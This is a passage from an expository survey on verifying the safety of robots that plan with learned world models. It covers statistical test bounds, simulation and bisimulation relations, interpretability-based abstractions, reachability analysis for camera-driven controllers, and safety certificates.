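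Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle, who held that physical systems implement computations trivially if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger and colleagues treat a causal match as necessary for a network to implement an algorithm, but leave open what else is required. Allowing only rotations would exclude the strangest maps, and they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. But small networks trained on special tasks do contain such variables, so the restriction can also exclude correct explanations.

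### What 10,000 successful tests show

Suppose we draw 10,000 state-action pairs independently from some distribution, test the step equation on each, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.0003. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003.

In a run of 1,000 steps, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for the individual steps, which is 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. This is called the union bound, and it holds even if the failures are not independent. So if we have proved that the abstract model never reaches the pit, and the labels and initial states match, the robot reaches the pit within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.3.

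After about 3,300 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative. Lowering it to one in a million for a run of 1,000 steps would require a per-step bound of one in a billion, and therefore about three billion tests without a failure.

We could instead use the 10,000 steps for ten complete runs of 1,000 steps each. If none contains a mismatch, the probability of a mismatch in another such run is at most 0.26, again with 95% confidence. This bound is about as good as the first and doesn't require adding up probabilities for single steps.

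The calculation with single steps also assumes that runs visit states as often as the tests did, at least on average over the 1,000 steps. The abstract model that passed six tests was wrong about three of the twelve combinations of position and action. If the test data came from a robot that nearly always keeps to the right, those three combinations together might come up only once in 100,000 tests. There would then be about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests all pass, and the bound of 0.0003 would be correct for this robot. But according to the abstract model, going left from "near" is harmless. A planner that relies on the model might send the robot left from position 2 every time, and the robot would be in the pit after two steps.

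The tests must also be ones that nobody used to choose τ or the abstract model. Suppose we try 100 maps, each of which fails on 0.5% of cases, and their failures are independent. Each map has only about a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is almost a half. If one passes and we calculate its bound from the same tests, we get 0.3%, which is below its true failure rate.

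The 36 tests for the robot in the corridor cover every state and action, so they establish more than these 10,000 do. If all 36 pass, the result holds whichever planner chooses the actions, without the 5% risk of an unlucky sample. A neural network has far too many internal states to test one by one, so a proof has to cover whole regions of states at once.

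## How do researchers obtain guarantees for learned world models?

A safety claim about a robot that plans with a learned world model depends on the world model simulating the real robot and its surroundings, and on an abstraction of that model simulating the model. Simulations compose, so a safety proof for the abstraction then also holds for the robot.

To see this, let an abstract state y be a partner of a real state r whenever some world-model state z is a partner of r and y is a partner of z. Suppose the real system steps from r to r′. Because z is a partner of r, the world model can step from z to a partner z′ of r′. Because y is a partner of z, the abstraction can then step from y to a partner y′ of z′. So y′ is a partner of r′, as simulation requires. The initial states and labels match for the same reason.

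A causal abstraction of the network concerns only the second link. Even a perfect account of how the network computes its predictions does not show whether the predictions are right.

The first link is hard to establish for a deterministic world model, which allows only one next state. If an encoder maps each real state to a single model state, simulation requires every prediction to be exactly right. One remedy is to add a margin. If the real next state is always within a known distance e of the prediction, we can let the model step to any state within e of its prediction, and this widened model simulates the real system. For the robot that slips one centimetre per step, suppose the original model predicts that it stands still. With a margin of one centimetre, the robot in the widened model can reach the pit after 200 steps. We can therefore prove that the real robot is safe for 199 steps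 but no longer, which is correct.

But someone has to establish that e holds at every state. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) compares learned world models with the simplified simulations that engineers have long used. It observes that researchers evaluate the learned models by the accuracy of their predictions, the rewards they lead to and how their images look. None of these measures limits how wrong a particular prediction can be.

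### A world model in place of a camera

Some robots have a controller network that turns camera images into actions. We may know the robot's equations of motion, but we have no equation for the image the camera will produce in a given position. Some researchers therefore train a world model to generate the image and use the model in place of the camera. A verifier can then follow a whole set of physical states through the generated images and the controller's actions to the next physical states.

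*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that generates exactly one image for each state. The method starts with a small box of initial states and bounds the actions the controller could take on the images from that box. The equations of motion then give a new box that contains every possible next state. Repeating this produces a sequence of boxes that covers all runs of the substitute system up to a fixed time. If the boxes are not enough to determine whether the runs are safe, the method marks the initial box as unknown and splits it.

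They tested this on a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables. With the same time limit, splitting along every variable left 21.88% of the initial states unknown, while splitting along the variable that most affects the controller's actions left 8.18%.

A real camera can produce different images in the same place, depending on light and weather, and a model with one image per state omits this variation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs for such conditions, each a physical quantity with a fixed range. The proofs cover every combination of values within these ranges and let the conditions change at every step. They involve no probabilities, despite the word "stochastic" in the title.

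In their test case, a car must stop before it hits an obstacle. They divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found an unsafe run from 3,498 others. The remaining 1,825 were unresolved after 550 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them. When they replaced the world model with an older generator of greyscale images, they resolved every cell, including the 38% that an earlier verifier had left unresolved.

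All these results apply to the substitute system. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. They compared its images with simulated frames not used to train it, and the average similarity was 0.82, where 1 means identical. The generator used in earlier work averaged 0.49. These averages do not rule out a rare image on which the real car would fail to brake.

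The first link can hold even if the generated images are imperfect, because the camera affects the car only through the controller. It would be enough to show that the controller's action on any real image lies within the range that the verifier allowed for. Geng and colleagues train their model partly towards this by penalising differences between the controller's actions on real and generated images. Training makes these differences small on the sampled states, but a proof would need a bound on them at every state.

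### Abstractions built from samples of the real system

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, establish both links at once. They have only sampled states and the states that follow them, with no equations for the system. An encoder compresses each state to two numbers, and they divide the resulting plane into cells. Several real states can share the same two numbers, so one point in the plane may have many possible next points. They estimate this set of points with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose error can be bounded if the system is smooth enough. Then they add a step from one cell to another unless the estimate, widened by the error bound, rules it out.

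They also label cells cautiously. They label a cell unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can map to it.

During training, they also fit what most people would call the world model, a neural network that predicts the next point in the plane. They leave this network out of the abstraction and point out that it has no guarantee, so their proof applies only to the real system.

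Their largest example is a robot with 24 distance sensors and two position coordinates, for a total of 26 dimensions. They proved that the robot reaches its goal without a collision from about 48% of the two-dimensional space. These 26 dimensions are much easier to compress to two than 26 independent quantities would be, because the obstacles do not move and the robot's position therefore determines its sensor readings.

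Reed and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99.99%, which allows for the chance that they mapped the safe, unsafe and goal regions wrongly from samples. The error bound on the steps depends on further assumptions, such as a known limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes from one state to the next, and the 99.99% does not include the risk that these assumptions are false.

For systems with random noise, Nazeri and colleagues use data to compute the transition probability ranges of an interval Markov decision process. Each sample shows what happened from only one state in a cell, so they extend it to the others with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change relative to a change in the present state. Around each observed next state, they draw a box containing every state the system could have reached from elsewhere in the same cell with the same noise.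 The fraction of boxes entirely inside a target cell gives the lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the fraction that touch the cell gives the upper bound. They then widen this range to allow for sampling error.

The result is a probabilistic simulation that holds with 95% confidence in the experiments, provided the noise in different coordinates is independent. The guarantee covers all plans at once, including one computed from the same data, so it still holds when a planner favors states that were rarely tested.

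The method takes a lot of data. Their largest system is a robot that moves in a plane, described by two positions and two speeds. They divided its states into 810,000 cells and used a simulator to generate 25,000 samples for each cell and each of nine actions, about 180 billion in all. They certified that the robot reaches its goal with a probability of at least 0.87. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the bound fell to 0.50.

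The method also never rules out a step, because a step missing from the data may still be possible. Every move might therefore lead to the pit with some small probability. Over an endless run, the imaginary opponent can use these small probabilities to make a fall certain, so we cannot prove that the robot will probably stay safe forever.

### Keeping errors small on long runs

The margin e limits the error of one step, but such errors can add up. An *approximate bisimulation* prevents this by pairing concrete states with abstract states within a permitted distance of them, and requiring the next states of any pair to form a pair again. Paired states therefore stay within that distance at every later step. If the abstract runs stay further than that from the pit, no concrete run can enter it. No such relation exists between the slipping robot and the model that stands still, because they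 drift apart.

Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, let the permitted distance between a system and its abstraction vary with the system's state. In one of their examples, a number between 1 and 16 doubles at every step. Suppose we need an accuracy of 0.5 near 1 but only 3 near 13. An abstraction with the same accuracy everywhere would need 32 states, while theirs needs 8.

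Some researchers use a program that guesses a relation from sampled steps and a solver that searches the whole state space for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the samples and guesses again. The relation is proved once the solver shows that no counterexample exists. They also prove that a suitable relation always exists for a class of systems in which runs that start close together stay close and all runs settle at the same point.

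The method assumes that the system's equations are known. We know them for a trained network because we have its weights, so the method could in principle establish the second link. But the experiments have only two dimensions, and according to the paper, the solver can usually handle only problems with fewer than about eight variables.

| Work | Largest system | Relation | How established | Covers the real system? |
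|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 4 dimensions, seen through images | over-approximation up to a fixed time | proof | no |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 2 dimensions, seen through images | over-approximation up to a fixed time | proof | no |
| Reed and colleagues | 26 dimensions, reduced to 2 | simulation | statistical, at least 99.99% | yes, under smoothness assumptions |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 4 dimensions | probabilistic simulation | statistical, 95% | yes, under assumptions about noise and smoothness |
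| Coppola and colleagues | 2 dimensions | approximate bisimulation | proof | yes, if the equations are right |

None of these methods intervenes on a network's internal activations. Geng and colleagues come closest when they blank out patches of an image to find which pixels affect the controller, but they use this only for training. The proofs do not need interventions, because a bound that holds for a whole region covers every state in it, including any that an intervention could produce.

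### From a candidate τ to a proof

Suppose that interpretability research has suggested a map τ from a world model's internal states to a few abstract states. We can use it to build a sound simulation, even if we do not trust it:

1. For each abstract state, find a region that contains every internal state that τ sends there. Put the internal states that τ does not translate into one extra abstract state and treat it as unsafe.
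2. Label an abstract state "pit" if any internal state in its region might be in the pit.
3. For each region and action, compute bounds that contain everything the network could output.
4. Add an abstract step to every region that these bounds touch.
5. Make an abstract state initial if the encoder could produce an internal state in its region.
6. Give the result to a model checker, a program that examines all runs of a finite system.

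This works because, for any internal state z in the region of y and any action a, the network's output f(z, a) lies both within the bounds and in the region of some abstract state y′. The bounds therefore touch that region, so step 4 added an abstract step from y to y′. This is the matching condition for a simulation and an instance of the soundness condition for abstract steps. The proof does not require the internal states in a region to behave alike.

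For example, let the internal state be a single number z between 0 and 5, with "pit" below 1, "near" from 1 up to 3, and "far" from 3 to 5. Moving left subtracts 1 and moving right adds 1, keeping z between 0 and 5. A controller moves right in "near" and left in "far". From either band, the new z is between 2 and 4, so the abstract steps lead only to "near" and "far", and a robot that starts in either band never reaches the pit.

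The bands are not interventionally consistent, even for the moves this controller makes, because going right from 1 leads to "near" and going right from 2.5 leads to "far". The same happens in Reed and colleagues' 26-dimensional example, where a safe run and an unsafe run start in the same cell near an obstacle. Their abstraction leaves such cells undecided, but its proofs about other cells are still sound.

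How much we can prove depends on how tight the bounds are. Suppose the network computes z − 1 as the difference between two hidden units, 2z and z + 1. In "far", the first unit is between 6 and 10 and the second between 4 and 6. Using only these intervals, we get a difference between 0 and 6, which adds a false step into the pit. The range is too wide because the intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same z. Polyhedral methods keep linear relations between the units and find the correct range, from 2 to 4. We can also split "far" at z = 4. The intervals then give 1 to 4 for one half and 2 to 5 for the other, neither of which includes the pit.

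The same calculation can include the first link. Suppose we know that the real robot's next state, after encoding, is always within 1 of the network's prediction. We then widen the correct range of 2 to 4 by 1 on each side. The new range of 1 to 5 still does not include the pit, so the proof also covers the real robot for runs of any length. The errors do not accumulate from step to step, because each abstract step already starts from every position in a band.

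The number of dimensions is the obstacle in a real network, since splitting a region in half along each of 100 coordinates produces 2¹⁰⁰ pieces. *FAME* (2026) notes that the alternative, exact calculation, is generally NP-hard and does not scale to large networks. A good τ could help if only a few directions in the network's activations matter for safety, because we would then need to split only along those. But the region for "near" also contains every permitted setting of the other coordinates, and the bounds have to hold for all of them. If those coordinates have an effect that the interpretability research missed, the bounds become wide and the proof fails, so a mistake in τ can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one.

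No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have carried out this procedure with abstract states found by interpretability. The nearest work concerns *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network on a continuous region of inputs. It can also prove that the agreement holds under internal interventions, where the activations patched into the network vary within a continuous range. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that the search for a circuit gives a stable result. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Gross and colleagues used a mechanistic interpretation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. These results are about what a network computes from an input, whereas a safety proof for a world model would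 also have to follow its states from one step to the next.

### Certificates instead of abstractions

Abate argues that a finite abstraction is often unnecessary. Methods that build one tend to be slow or to produce huge numbers of states. A *certificate* is instead a single function on the concrete states, and if it meets certain conditions, the property being verified holds.

For the robot with the three bands, the function b(z) = z − 1 is enough. It is negative in the pit and at least 0 wherever the robot starts. If it is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after the next move, because the controller always moves the robot to a position between 2 and 4. So the robot never enters the pit. Proving that something will happen takes a different kind of function. To prove that a program stops, for example, researchers look for a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.

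In a *neural proof*, the certificate is a neural network. One program trains the network on sampled steps until it meets the certificate's conditions on those steps, and a solver then searches the whole state space for violations. Any violation becomes a new training example. Coppola and colleagues use the same guess-and-check loop for relations. The method requires full knowledge of the system's equations, so applied to a world model it would prove something about the model but would not establish the first link. Abate also describes a variant that checks samples instead of using a solver, which needs no equations but gives only a statistical guarantee.

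A safety certificate resembles an abstraction. It divides the states into those where b is at least 0 and those where b is negative, and shows that no step leads from the first group to the second. Such a coarse abstraction takes little computation because it covers only one property. To check whether the robot can always get back to its charger, we would need a new certificate, whereas a bisimulation would let us check both properties. If the search for a certificate fails, we still don't know whether the system is safe.

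### Verifying a model while it learns

All these methods check a fixed system. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes making verification part of learning. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with anyone. The programmer writes this requirement as a logical formula, and software turns the formula into the reward that the robot learns from. As it learns, the robot also builds an abstract world model that a model checker can analyse. If the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier rejects the change to the robot's behaviour or sends the robot to collect more data. When the robot encounters something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model writes a small program describing the changed warehouse, and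 the verifier checks the program before the robot relies on it.

A running estimate of how far the abstraction can be trusted in each place is the most relevant part for the first link. Delgrange points out that existing estimates usually assume that the data come from the same distribution, or that the robot has already explored everywhere. Suppose the robot has trained mainly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts that use it. An average error measured in the corridor would not reveal the danger, but a local estimate would mark the shortcut as uncertified.

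One way to use such estimates is *safe policy improvement*. The robot keeps every world model compatible with its data, and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. One of these models would include forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would stay in the corridor. Certifying the shortcut would require data from it, which the robot cannot collect itself without making uncertified trips.
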